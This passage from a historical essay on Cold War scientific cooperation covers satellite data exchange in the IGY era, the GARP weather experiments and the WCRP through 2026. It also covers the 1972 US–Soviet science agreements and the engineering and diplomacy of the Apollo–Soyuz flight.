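| Plans before launch | Announced in July 1955, with many later details and setbacks made public | Confirmed in September 1956, with a vague outline in June 1957 |
| Launch rocket | NSC 5520 kept the means of launching secret | Existence of the missile announced in August 1957, design kept secret |
| Transmission frequency | Proposed to CSAGI in September 1956 | Published from June 1957 and sent to Berkner on 16 August |
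| Satellite design | Much of it described before launch | Described in *Pravda* on 9 October 1957, after launch |
| Raw recordings of the other's satellites | No agreed duty to send them | No agreed duty to send them |
| Satellite data in World Data Center B's tally to March 1960 | None listed as received | None listed as sent |

Scientists also exchanged information outside the official system. Walsh (2001), in *Communicating science in the Sputnik era*, found that Van Allen's group and Soviet space physicists kept up formal and informal contacts from 1957 to 1959 and shared theories and data. He attributes this to their personal determination to put science before politics. Much of his evidence comes from interviews with Van Allen and letters from the Soviet physicist Yuri Galperin, so it reflects how participants remembered their own conduct, though he also used Van Allen's papers from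 the time. These contacts may explain how the physicists followed each other's work while their committees were still arguing over who should send the tapes.

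## Setting priorities for weather and climate research, 1961 to today

Satellites caused the IGY's worst quarrels over data, but they soon became an area where the two governments could cooperate. The United States launched the first weather satellite, TIROS I, on 1 April 1960. Meteorologists hoped that pictures from orbit would fill the blank areas on their maps, which were mostly over oceans.

Early in 1961 the physicist Bruno Rossi, who advised President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, asked his MIT colleague Jule Charney for ideas on peaceful cooperation in space. Charney, who had led the Princeton group that made the first computer weather forecasts, brought in Thomas Malone, president of the American Meteorological Society. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, bases this account on Charney's and Malone's recollections and the letters of the Swedish meteorologist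 Bert Bolin. He warns that no other records exist to check them against.

Malone gathered leading meteorologists in Boston on 21 February. He and Charney then proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union start a joint study of the world's weather, both to improve forecasts and to find out whether people could modify weather and climate on a large scale. Few meteorologists seriously believed in weather control, according to Heymann, but the idea interested politicians and generals.

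Wiesner intended Kennedy to offer the plan to Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but the summit went badly and Kennedy took the idea to the United Nations instead. On 25 September he proposed "further cooperative efforts between all nations in weather prediction and eventually in weather control". The General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721 on 20 December, according to WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50*. In it, the Assembly asked the WMO to report on how to organise and pay for the work, and mentioned ICSU only as one of the bodies to consult. Malone, by his own account, lobbied for a second resolution. In Resolution 1802, adopted on 14 December 1962, the Assembly invited ICSU to develop a research programme to complement the WMO's.

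Two programmes followed, the World Weather Watch for everyday forecasting and GARP for research. The Watch linked each country's stations, satellites and computing centres. Harry Wexler and Viktor Bugaev, the research directors of the American and Soviet weather services, drew up its plan. The WMO's congress approved the concept in April 1963, according to Rasmussen's history of the Watch. GARP took four years longer.

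### Bolin's small committee

The delay came mostly from scientists arguing over who should be in charge. The US national committee wanted a special committee like the one that had run the IGY. Officials of the IUGG wanted their geophysical union to run the programme, while its meteorological association wanted to run it itself. Graham Sutton, head of the British weather service, thought the WMO alone should run it. In November 1963 ICSU compromised on a committee, chaired by Bolin, to which four unions and five associations could nominate members.

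Bolin thought such a committee could not design anything. In May 1964, at a meeting in Florence, he persuaded it to support the American proposal and then to dissolve itself in favour of a working group under ICSU's space research committee. The IUGG's president, Joseph Kaplan, objected, and ICSU moved the work back under the IUGG. But Kaplan and Bolin were now free to choose the members, and they included two Soviet scientists, Alexander Obukhov and Kirill Kondratiev.

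The British meteorologist Reginald Sutcliffe complained of "a few dynamicists chosen on an individual basis with powers to co-opt" and would have preferred to encourage atmospheric science broadly. His objection had some merit, because only a few research groups then specialised in computer forecasting, and their leaders were writing the agenda for everyone. The agenda was also largely American. Only the United States had sent in a detailed proposal, while West Germany, Thailand, Israel and New Zealand had sent slighter ones. Bolin discussed the plans in Moscow in spring 1964 and sent Obukhov copies of his main letters, but by then the Americans had drafted the outline.

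In the summer of 1967 about 70 scientists reviewed the programme near Stockholm, and in October the WMO and ICSU agreed in Rome to establish GARP. They gave it a Joint Organizing Committee of 12 scientists, who served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. *GARP組織委員会第一回会合報告*, a report on the first session in April 1968 by the Japanese member, 小倉 (Ogura), lists two Americans, two Soviet scientists and one member each from eight other countries, with Bolin in the chair. The committee sent its proposals to ICSU and the WMO and could carry out only those that both approved. Governments could therefore block a project through the WMO, but the committee drew up the proposals.

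Members served as individuals, but that did not make them independent of their governments. Bugaev, one of the two Soviet members, was an official of the state weather service. The other, Monin, appears to be the party official who had met the IGY's organisers in Rome. Joseph Smagorinsky, one of the Americans, directed a government laboratory. Because they served as individuals, however, members could argue about the science without stating a national position, and nobody had to include every country's favourite subject in the programme. Bolin's committee also had a permanent staff drawn from both blocs. *Sixth Session of the Joint WMO/ICSU GARP Organizing Committee (JOC)*, a record from CMOS, the Canadian meteorologists' society, shows a Swede, an American and a Soviet scientist on the planning staff in 1971.

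### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

The committee began by asking how far ahead weather could be predicted and what observations that would require. According to UCAR's *Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) Records*, the limit for large-scale forecasts was then three to five days.

A computer forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid. It starts with the observed wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each box and uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change, a few minutes at a time. Any error in the starting values grows. In 1966 a panel under Charney estimated from computer models that small errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, a temperature error of 1 degree grows to 8 degrees after fifteen days, by which time the forecast is little better than the average for the season. This implied a limit of roughly two weeks for useful forecasts.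 Halving the initial error would gain only about five days, so better observations were worth paying for, but only up to a point.

Charney had already noted that meteorologists knew much less about the southern hemisphere, the tropics and the air over the oceans than about the northern continents, and he thought ordinary stations and weather ships could never fill such large gaps. In 1962 he proposed developing new instruments over five to ten years, then measuring the whole atmosphere once or twice a day for several weeks or months, and using the record to improve and test the computer models. Governments would not have to commit to permanent spending until they knew which instruments were useful.

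Tropical clouds were a second gap. Storm clouds over warm oceans carry much heat and moisture into the upper air, but a cloud a few kilometres wide was far smaller than a model's grid box. Modellers therefore needed a rule for estimating the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's average conditions, a method called parameterization, but no one had good enough measurements to write the rule.

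GARP's planners required each experiment to supply something the forecast models lacked. This test was narrower than the IGY's and made it easier to refuse proposals. The programme's first two large experiments each addressed one of the two gaps in the models.

### The Atlantic experiment of 1974

Planners first intended to study tropical clouds around the Marshall Islands in the western Pacific, where storm clusters are most frequent and the United States had bases. In March 1970 a planning conference in Brussels moved the experiment to the Atlantic. The only reason given in the conference report was that the Pacific site would probably not get enough international support.

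Zhang, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic*, found the reason for the move in Charney's papers at MIT. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that ships and aircraft could not use the Marshall Islands as a base. Without a nearby base, the experiment would have cost far more. Japan withdrew after the move and organised its own experiment in the East China Sea. The scientists had wanted an ocean free of monsoon winds. The African monsoon affects the Atlantic site, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that this did not hinder the work.

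The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE) ran from June to September 1974, with its headquarters in Dakar, Senegal. More than 5,000 people from 72 countries took part, using 39 ships, 13 aircraft, over 1,000 land stations and six satellites. An archive at NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, lists 13 Soviet ships that supplied ocean data, which suggests the Soviet Union provided about a third of the fleet. Soviet scientists had rehearsed in the tropical Atlantic in 1972. Their shipborne radar work served as a prototype for the American and Canadian radars used in GATE.

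UCAR's *GATE* describes the ships as forming an outer hexagon about 800 kilometres across, an inner one of 350 kilometres and, in the last phase, a small triangle within that. Ships on a ring launched balloons to measure wind, temperature and humidity at each height, so scientists could calculate how much air and moisture entered and left the enclosed area. Radar and aircraft recorded the storms inside it. Comparing the storms with the flows of air and moisture showed how the clouds affected the air around them, which modellers needed to know. Every day a team of five chose the flights based on the weather and the remaining gaps in the data.

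A ring of ships is more vulnerable than separate stations, because poor readings from a few ships can spoil the calculation for the whole area. *The world according to GATE (and GARP)* (Phillips, 2014) reports participants' memories of such a failure. Most ships tracked their balloons with radio signals from Omega, a land-based navigation system, and the signals were weak in the middle of the experiment. The organisers moved the *Vanguard*, a NASA ship with its own tracking radar, into the centre of the array, and the Soviet Union also repositioned one of its ships. Programmers in Washington later recovered some of the damaged wind data at considerable expense.

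GATE showed that much of the rain from tropical storm clusters falls from broad sheets of cloud that spread out from the tall storm towers. Simple cloud rules had ignored these sheets, and scientists have used GATE's measurements to test those rules ever since.

### Measuring the whole atmosphere, 1978–1979

The second gap was in global observations. The First GARP Global Experiment, later renamed the Global Weather Experiment, ran from December 1978 to November 1979, with two periods of intensive observation. According to SSEC's *FGGE*, one of its aims was to design the best combination of instruments for routine forecasting, so it was also a trial of the permanent system that might follow.

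Most of the new equipment went to the southern oceans. Countries supplied some 368 drifting buoys between October 1978 and July 1979, according to figures given at a 1979 WMO meeting. The buoys measured at least air pressure and sea temperature. Ships and aircraft placed 301 of them between 20° and 65° south. The 41 ships came from about 15 countries and took part voluntarily, and many were already heading to the region.

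The Soviet Union sent research ships on 26 cruises, according to the British Oceanographic Data Centre, but *Soviet Space Cooperation* calls the Soviet contribution "less successful" than a joint test of research rockets with the United States. The Soviet Union had promised to put a weather satellite in a fixed position over the Indian Ocean, one of five meant to watch the tropics and middle latitudes. The satellite was not ready in time, so the United States moved one of its older satellites there instead. GARP could not penalise members for breaking promises, and it relied on another member having equipment to spare.

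The experiment gave modellers their first nearly complete record of the global atmosphere over a year. The buoys showed that the belt of low pressure around Antarctica was deeper than earlier maps had suggested. The useful range of forecasts has since grown by roughly a day per decade. GARP accounts for only part of this gain, much of which came from faster computers and better satellites.

### From weather to climate

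Climate had been GARP's second objective from the beginning. According to a foreword by Bolin, quoted on the blog All Our Yesterdays, a 1972 United Nations conference on the environment recommended that the WMO and ICSU use GARP to study the causes of climatic change and whether they were natural or human. Two years later GARP scientists held a conference in Stockholm on the physical basis of climate. Climate required a different kind of programme because it depends on the oceans, ice, land surface and gases in the air, while a weather forecast depends mainly on the present state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists could therefore no longer set the agenda alone.

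Zillman (2009), in *A History of Climate Activities*, recounts how the new programme began. The WMO convened a World Climate Conference in Geneva in February 1979, and about 350 specialists from 53 countries attended its first week. That spring the WMO's congress set up a World Climate Programme with four parts, for data, applications, impacts and research. The WMO and ICSU sponsored the research part together, as they had GARP, and it began in 1980 as the WCRP. According to WMO's *World Climate Research Programme*, the WCRP's two main objectives have always been to determine how far climate can be predicted and how human activity affects it. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission became the third sponsor in 1993.

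A Joint Scientific Committee replaced GARP's organising committee and kept its method. Specialists proposed a project and wrote a scientific plan, and the committee decided whether the project served the two objectives. Governments then offered ships, instruments and money.

The Tropical Ocean–Global Atmosphere project (TOGA) is an example of this method. Every few years the surface of the eastern and central equatorial Pacific warms. This event, called El Niño, brings floods to Peru and drought to Indonesia. The El Niño of 1982–83 was one of the strongest of the century, but scientists recognised it only when it was well under way, partly because dust from a Mexican volcano had distorted satellite readings of sea temperature. Oceanographers and meteorologists had already begun to suspect that such events were predictable. The starting state of the atmosphere is useful for forecasting only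 for a few weeks, but warm water beneath the surface takes months to cross the Pacific, so tracking it might make it possible to forecast further ahead.

TOGA began in January 1985 with a fixed term of ten years. Its planners wanted to know how predictable the tropical ocean and the global atmosphere were months to years ahead, whether models that joined the two could make the predictions, and what permanent observing system the forecasts would need. In 1986 Mark Cane and Stephen Zebiak, of Columbia University, used a simplified model of this kind to forecast an El Niño, and a moderate one developed. By the end of 1994 the United States and its partners had completed an array of about 70 moored buoys across the equatorial Pacific, which measured winds, and water temperatures to a depth of 500 metres, and sent the data by satellite.

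In 1992–93 TOGA scientists also held a field campaign in the western Pacific. Zhang and colleagues point out that it resembled the experiment that the Joint Chiefs had forced out of the region in 1970, though with fewer ships and aircraft than GATE. When a very strong El Niño developed in 1997, the buoys showed warm water moving east beneath the surface before the sea warmed off Peru. Several centres forecast the warming months ahead, although most underestimated its strength.

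### Shared weather and secret oceans

Weather services in Moscow and Washington need daily observations from each other's territory, so the exchange was useful to both sides whatever they thought of each other. Most weather reports also lose much of their military value within days, so sharing them gave little away. Taxpayers could judge the results for themselves from the forecasts. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in March 1962 that a joint weather satellite system would be a great service to mankind. Robert White, an American meteorologist and administrator, later credited GARP with easing worries in both capitals about the circuits carrying weather data between them.

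The agreement did not cover the military's own measurements. The United States flew secret weather satellites for its armed forces through the 1960s and acknowledged them only in 1973. From 1967 to 1972 it also secretly seeded clouds over Laos and neighbouring countries to make rain fall on North Vietnamese supply routes, although Kennedy had proposed to the United Nations that countries cooperate on weather control.

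Ocean data were more sensitive than weather data, because submarines hide in the oceans and the measurements stay useful for years. In 1985 the US Navy launched Geosat, a satellite that measured the height of the sea surface by radar. Small differences in that height reveal variations in the Earth's gravity, which matter for aiming missiles, so the Navy kept the first 18 months of measurements secret. It then moved the satellite to repeat the path of an earlier, public satellite, where new readings would reveal little more about gravity. Scientists could use these readings, and tracked the El Niño of 1986–87 with them. The Navy released the secret measurements in 1995. Two years later the United States and Russia published an atlas of the Arctic Ocean that included measurements both had kept classified.

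By the 1990s the exchange also faced a commercial threat, because some European weather services wanted to sell data that others gave away. The WMO's members responded in 1995 with Resolution 40, which kept a core of essential data free and let countries attach conditions to the rest. According to the WMO, the resolution restored the commitment to free exchange, but members recognised that they needed a stronger policy.

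### Setting research and assessing it

Governments were more willing to let individual scientists choose research questions than announce the answers. In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to assess what was known about greenhouse gases. They warned that temperatures in the first half of the twenty-first century could rise more than at any time in human history, and they called for regular assessments. The WMO's congress of 1987 agreed, but Zillman records that it wanted the assessments to operate "under the overall guidance of governments" rather than be run solely by scientists serving in their personal capacities.

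This decision led to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which first met in November 1988. Scientists write its reports by assessing published research, but governments are its members and approve the reports. The first report was finished in August 1990 after long and difficult negotiations. Governments understandably wanted a say in the findings but not in research plans, because a finding that emissions are dangerous creates pressure to reduce them, whereas a research plan commits a government to little. The negotiations are slow, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it.

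The WCRP, by contrast, coordinates new research. Its model comparison project, CMIP, asks modelling centres around the world to run the same experiments, and IPCC authors rely heavily on the results. The CMIP and IPCC schedules can conflict. In April 2026 the WCRP's committee discussed worries that journals were reviewing papers based on new CMIP data too slowly to meet the IPCC's deadline. The division of labour is not absolute, because the WCRP is also completing its own assessment of tipping points in the climate system.

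### The WCRP in 2026

The WMO, the oceanographic commission and the International Science Council now sponsor the WCRP. WCRP (2026), the report of the committee's April session, describes core projects on subjects such as the oceans, ice and water, and shorter "Lighthouse Activities" on newer problems, such as deliberate climate intervention. Proposals from these groups need the committee's approval. In April the committee accepted most of their nominations for new members but held back two for the water project, because too few of that project's members came from poorer countries. The committee has also begun drafting the priorities for 2029 onwards.

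The programme costs very little to coordinate. WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*, a forecast from May 2025, projected an income of 950,000 Swiss francs for 2026, including 457,000 from a US government grant. Without the grant, and with less from the WMO, the projection was 381,000. According to the April report, the US grant is gone and the WMO has reduced its share. The committee drew on reserves for 2026 but cannot draw on them as much in 2027, and it is looking for money from foundations and companies. Most of the research does not depend on this budget, since national agencies pay for it and scientists volunteer much of their time.

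The United States has also withdrawn from some of the bodies around the WCRP. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC replied that participation remained open to every member of the United Nations or the WMO. The United States has decided to leave UNESCO too, the parent body of the oceanographic commission. It remains in the WMO, but Reuters' *UN weather agency reviews priorities as funding falls short* reported in August 2026 that it was among dozens of countries late with their fees, and that the WMO planned to cut posts.

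American modelling groups have been among the main contributors to CMIP, but US budget cuts threaten their part in the current round. E&E News' *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* reports that the project will continue even without the American groups, because scientists elsewhere can run the same experiments on their own computers.

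## US–Soviet science agreements and Apollo–Soyuz, 1972–1982

Meteorologists wrote the research plan for GARP, and governments then decided what to contribute. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made the political decision first, signing agreements to cooperate in space, science and technology, environmental protection and medicine. Engineers had already worked out a project for the space agreement, but in science and the environment, specialists had to settle most topics after the signing.

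### Eleven agreements in two years

The two countries already exchanged scientists under a government agreement of January 1958 and a 1959 agreement between their academies, according to the National Academies. A scientist could spend a month or more in a laboratory in the other country. In 1970 and 1971 American officials began to look for joint projects instead of visits, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. GAO later examined how the science, environment and space agreements worked in their first 18 months.

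Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, considered the agreements politically unimportant but thought they would show that the two countries had common interests. He wrote in his memoirs that he used the coming summit "to prod our two bureaucracies" into making the agreements. The White House and the departments argued over who would get the credit. In a memorandum to Nixon before the summit, Kissinger listed seven agreements, including ones on shipping, trade and naval incidents, and advised him that only the commercial matters were likely to need much time with the Soviet leaders.

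Nixon told Congress on 1 June that the four scientific agreements would create "a steadily growing vested interest" in good relations. At the summit, he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also signed a statement of principles that committed their countries to set up joint commissions wherever feasible, to give their cooperation "a permanent character".

By 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had added agreements on agriculture, transport, the oceans, atomic energy (including fusion), energy, housing and the development of an artificial heart. Thomas-Noone, in Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*, counts 11 agreements and 250 working groups.

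### Choosing topics after the signing

NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences oversaw the space agreement themselves. The science and environmental agreements each had a joint commission or committee, which normally met at least once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow. Joint working groups of specialists proposed projects in each field to the commission or committee, which approved them and named the institutions that would do the work.

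Officials met in July 1972, two months after the science and technology agreement was signed, and chose six broad areas: energy, computers in management, agriculture, microbiology, water resources and chemical catalysis. Agriculture later moved to its own agreement. By October the working groups had proposed 54 topics. The commission approved 28 of them in March 1973 and another 16, in new areas, that November. GAO noted that these were subjects of common interest and had not yet been defined as research projects.

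The environmental agreement was even broader, naming 11 areas from air pollution to earthquake prediction. By November 1973 its 17 working groups had identified 109 topics. The wildlife and permafrost groups could not agree on which of them should study polar bears. Soviet members of the cities group wanted to work on composting because much Soviet rubbish was organic, but the Americans had less organic waste and had found composting uneconomical.

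Simple correspondence could take months. On 21 May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information on water projects. The Soviet reply was dated 15 August, and the bureau received a translation on 30 September. The Soviet side then proposed to send 22 people in late October and to supply the information during the visit. The Americans wanted the information first, and the visit was postponed.

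Neither the science agreement nor the environmental one had its own American budget, so agencies paid for the work out of funds meant for other things. Translation cost about $10 a page, and one American group could not evaluate Soviet papers on marine pollution because it had no money to translate them. The leader of a catalysis project could not find an American scientist who was qualified, fluent in Russian and willing to take part. The Soviet side was short of hard currency and wanted each host country to pay its visitors' expenses, which some American agencies had no legal authority to do.

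GAO thought that fewer, better-funded projects would produce more. The agencies agreed in principle, but the system encouraged long lists of projects. A working group could show progress by adding a topic at almost no cost, and nobody had to fund the research until later.

A few projects had a clearer purpose. In one, on magnetohydrodynamic generation, each side would supply something the other lacked. This method makes electricity by passing very hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. The Soviet Union had a 25-megawatt generator of this kind near Moscow, and the US Department of the Interior awarded a $171,000 contract to design an American channel, the duct that carries the gas, for testing in the Soviet machine.

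### A space flight with a fixed date

Planning for a joint space flight began before the summit. In October 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, began corresponding with the Soviet Academy, and American engineers flew to Moscow a year later. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978, reproduced online by Apollo Explorer), diplomats and intelligence officials had warned the engineers that the Soviets would talk endlessly and then refuse to cooperate. In January 1971 George Low, then NASA's acting administrator, proposed a common docking system and a possible joint mission, as NASA recounts. By April 1972 the two sides had agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz.

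According to Ezell and Ezell, the Soviet government sent back a much longer draft of the space agreement on 20 May, four days before the signing. Low went to the State Department that afternoon and worked on the text until the middle of the night. He removed a section on communications satellites because private companies ran them in the United States and NASA could not negotiate on their behalf. He approved the last changes by telephone from a dinner in San Diego. Nixon and Kosygin, the Soviet premier, signed the agreement on 24 May.

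The signed agreement set the flight for 1975. Ezell and Ezell argue that this date all but guaranteed success, and they contrast the agreement with the arms-limitation agreement that Nixon signed two days later, which had no comparable timetable. GAO gives a broader explanation, that the project had a precise goal and enough money and that neither side could complete its part if the other failed. Both sides also approved agendas and minutes in writing and dealt with many problems in regular telephone calls.

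### Two docking mechanisms that fitted together

On earlier spacecraft, one vehicle carried a probe that entered a cone on the other, so two vehicles with probes could not dock. The engineers wanted an "androgynous" mechanism, with the same kind of connecting parts on each craft, so that either could take the active role.

In late 1971 the two sides agreed on a docking design. Each spacecraft would have a ring with three solid guides, mounted on movable rods. As the craft met, the guides would align the rings and latches would hook them together. The rods would absorb the remaining motion, then pull the ring back until the two hulls touched. Stronger latches would lock the hulls together, and a seal would keep the air in.

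According to Ezell and Ezell, the agreed minutes fixed the shape and size of the guides but left each side free to design its own shock absorbers. The American absorbers were hydraulic, while the Soviet ones used screws and an electromechanical system. Each country built its own mechanism, so neither had to copy the other's internal design or reveal how it manufactured the parts. Ezell and Ezell add that the engineers prepared the joint drawings together, using a mixture of conventions. The engineers tested the two mechanisms together in Houston in late 1973, well before the flight.

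### Soyuz lowers its air pressure

The cabin atmospheres were harder to reconcile. Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure. Soyuz normally held something like ordinary air at about 760 millimetres. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles as the pressure falls. To avoid this, he would have had to breathe pure oxygen for a long time beforehand.

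Using the same atmosphere in both craft would have been the simplest solution, but according to Ezell and Ezell, the engineers rejected it because Apollo could not operate above 325 millimetres of mercury and Soviet fire-safety rules limited oxygen in Soyuz to 40 percent. At Apollo's usual pressure, a 40 percent mixture would have supplied only about two-thirds as much oxygen as air at sea level.

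Soviet engineers offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while it was docked with Apollo. On the rehearsal flight in December 1974, the crew lowered it to about 510 millimetres of mercury. The United States built a docking module to connect the two spacecraft. It was a cylinder about 5 feet wide and 10 feet long, with a hatch at each end. Two men could enter it, close the hatches and adjust the pressure before moving into the other spacecraft.

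In October 1972 the Americans also learned through these talks that no Soyuz had ever carried a supply of pressurised gas, so a crew could not have replaced air lost through a leak. The Soviet side agreed to add an emergency system, as NASA had suggested.

American astronauts trained with cosmonauts at Star City, near Moscow, and Soviet crews trained in Houston. The visits gave the Americans access to places and people that Soviet officials had kept hidden. According to The Space Review, Konstantin Bushuyev, the project's Soviet technical director, had been one of Korolev's senior designers and had worked on missiles since 1946. In the spring of 1975, the American crews stood beside the launch pad at Baikonur, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

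### What NASA learned about Soviet accidents

On 30 June 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11, who were not wearing spacesuits, died while returning from Salyut, the first space station. A Soviet commission announced on 12 July that the cabin had lost pressure because of a failure in its sealing, but did not say what had failed. Robert Gilruth, director of NASA's Houston centre, was preparing to launch Apollo 15 and asked Boris Petrov, a leading Soviet space official, whether the same thing could happen to Apollo. Petrov replied that it could not, because a specific part of the Soyuz descent vehicle had failed. Ezell and Ezell report that NASA kept its launch plans, but Petrov had given Gilruth nothing he could check.

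The Americans then heard conflicting explanations. In December 1971 a Soviet engineer seemed to blame a valve, but in June 1973 a senior cosmonaut told reporters the hatch seals were the cause. Glynn Lunney, NASA's technical director for the project, wanted a detailed written report and a regular exchange of information about failures.

According to Ezell and Ezell, Bushuyev gave a full account in Moscow in October 1973. Twelve small explosive charges that should have fired in sequence to separate two sections of the spacecraft had all fired at once. The shock opened a valve that should have opened only near the ground. The craft was 168 kilometres up, and the crew died within about 30 seconds. Data radioed to the ground showed the craft's thrusters working against the force of the escaping air, and investigators found explosive residue in the valve.

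Soviet engineers had redesigned the valve, weakened the charges and required crews to wear spacesuits for launch and re-entry. They tested the changes on two uncrewed flights before two men flew in September 1973. NASA's engineers calculated that Bushuyev's account fitted the pressure data. This check mattered more than his candour, because the Americans could test the explanation against physics without inspecting a Soviet factory. The Americans had still waited more than two years for the information, and Bushuyev apparently had to persuade people at home to release it.

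Soviet officials told the truth about the spacecraft that Americans would board, but they protected secrets about the rest of the programme, including other failures. American tracking stations had reported that the space station Salyut 2 broke into many pieces in April 1973. Petrov told Low that Salyut 2 had been a test of automatic controls, with no plans for a crew, and that another craft, Cosmos 557, had nothing to do with manned flight. Both statements were misleading. Historians now know that Salyut 2 was a military station that lost pressure, and that Cosmos 557 was another space station that failed soon after launch.

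The Soviet account of Soyuz 15, which failed to dock with another station in August 1974, fell between these two cases. According to Ezell and Ezell, the Soviets told NASA that they had been testing an automatic docking system that the joint flight would not use. The explanation reassured Lunney but not Senator William Proxmire, who asked for a complete safety review and objected to risking astronauts' lives for vague diplomatic benefits.

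American openness also limited what NASA could learn. In late 1974 the Soviet side offered five days' notice of its rehearsal flight, Soyuz 16, if NASA kept the date from the press. NASA officials thought that withholding news of an activity they were part of would break with their usual practice, and said they preferred not to be told until they could make the news public. Their tracking stations therefore began work only after the launch.

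In April 1975 a Soviet rocket failed on the way to orbit, and its two cosmonauts landed safely in the Soviet Union. On 8 April Bushuyev discussed the failure with Lunney by telephone, and NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, raised the question of Soviet readiness in a letter to President Ford. By early June, Fletcher had sent Proxmire a fuller explanation. Ezell and Ezell record that the failed rocket was an older model and that the newer one planned for the joint flight had flown ten times.

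### The flight and the bill for it

Soyuz lifted off on 15 July 1975, and Apollo followed some hours later. They docked on 17 July. Over the next two days the crews visited each other's craft and practised docking again. Each crew spoke the other's language. Soyuz landed on 21 July and Apollo came down in the Pacific on 24 July. In the one serious mishap, toxic fumes entered Apollo's cabin during the descent, and the crew recovered in hospital.

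NASA expected to spend $250 million on the project, not counting a spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million left over from the Moon programme. The Soviet government published no budget. NASA argued that the Soviet promise of a backup spacecraft balanced the $49.9 million American docking module. GAO disagreed, because the Soviet Union could use the backup on a later flight.

NASA's main practical argument for Apollo–Soyuz was that a common docking system would let each country rescue the other's crews. GAO doubted this. Apollo had only five 16-minute launch opportunities over five days to reach Soyuz, and the Soviet side needed at least 10 days to prepare a second launch. The next American spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, would not normally carry a docking module. NASA's other reasons included experience of working together and jobs for about 4,400 people.

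Critics also called the flight an expensive show. GAO accepted that televising the two greatest military rivals working together would have real political benefits, though these were hard to measure. The Soviet Union had announced this mission in advance, its first such announcement, and had begun to announce other Soyuz launches. The fixed date had helped the engineers, but the governments had agreed on no further joint flight, so after July 1975 neither side needed the other's spacecraft.

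### Who gained from the exchanges

Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told a House subcommittee in June 1972 that American work was ahead of Soviet work in several major fields. He attributed the lead to history, not ability. American project leaders praised Soviet theory but found Soviet production and quality control weak. These assessments raised the question of whether the United States would give more than it received.

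GAO asked the people running the projects who would benefit. Under the science agreement, the leaders of eight projects knew something of Soviet technology and gave a view. Leaders of four expected equal gains, and leaders of the other four expected the Soviet Union to gain more. In the environmental programme, six chairmen expected the exchange to favour the Soviet Union and five thought both sides could benefit. These were early opinions, and several coordinators said they did not know the state of Soviet technology in their fields. The State Department replied that Soviet experience could help the United States with almost any environmental problem.

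American officials limited the risk in fields where the United States was furthest ahead. In computing, they deliberately kept the work slow and shared theory instead of machines and programs. But they could not control what the Soviet Union learned from other sources. American officials refused a Soviet request to visit the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State because Soviet officials had refused three times to show Americans a comparable dam. The Soviets then asked an American company whose equipment was installed there and got a two-day tour and some technical information, so the American negotiators lost their bargaining position.

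Private trade was much larger than the scientific exchange. By the end of 1973, more than 40 American companies had signed or were negotiating cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union, and a government bank had helped finance the $342 million sale of a truck and engine plant. In 1976 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended new controls on the knowledge needed to design and make products, as well as on the products themselves. Thomas-Noone traces later restrictions on contact between scientists to this recommendation.

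From 1981 a government committee screened Soviet scientists who wanted to attend American conferences, and delayed or blocked visas for meetings on robotics, cryptography, fusion and computer memory. In 1982 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger said that American machines for making ball bearings had improved the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The presidents of Stanford, MIT, Cornell and the University of California objected to an attempt to classify parts of the research on integrated circuits. They argued that partial secrecy would be self-defeating and that only classifying the whole programme would contain the results.

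Weinberger's example was a commercial sale, so it is weak evidence about the harm done by joint research. GAO had found that the information exchanged under the science and environmental agreements was limited and of little technical benefit to the United States. Critics therefore had little evidence that these programmes had transferred much technology, but the programmes had also produced few results for supporters to defend.

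The science agreement was due to expire in May 1977, and President Carter's science adviser asked the academy to assess it. The National Research Council published the assessment as *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation* (1977), and the two governments renewed the agreement that year. By the time Ailes and Arthur Pardee (1986) evaluated the whole programme, its working groups included corrosion, polymers, physics and heat transfer, subjects closer to ordinary laboratory research than those of 1972. Carey, reviewing their book in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, thought the programme's record could be judged either favourably or unfavourably.

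### Afghanistan, Sakharov and the end of the agreements

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter stopped licensing high-technology exports in January 1980 and deferred most planned cultural and economic exchanges. He did not cancel the science agreements, but officials held fewer meetings under them.

Later that month the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky without trial. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming the country's best-known campaigner for human rights, had criticised the invasion. The US National Academy of Sciences, which had elected him a foreign associate, suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy but let individual exchanges continue. Many American scientists also refused to visit the Soviet Union or work with its official institutions, partly in protest against the imprisonment of the physicist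 Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky.

After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and announced that he would not renew the agreements on energy and on science and technology. These and the space agreement lapsed in 1982, according to the Reagan Library's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*. All three ran for fixed terms, so Reagan could let them expire without violating them. The United States suspended an extension of the transport agreement after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

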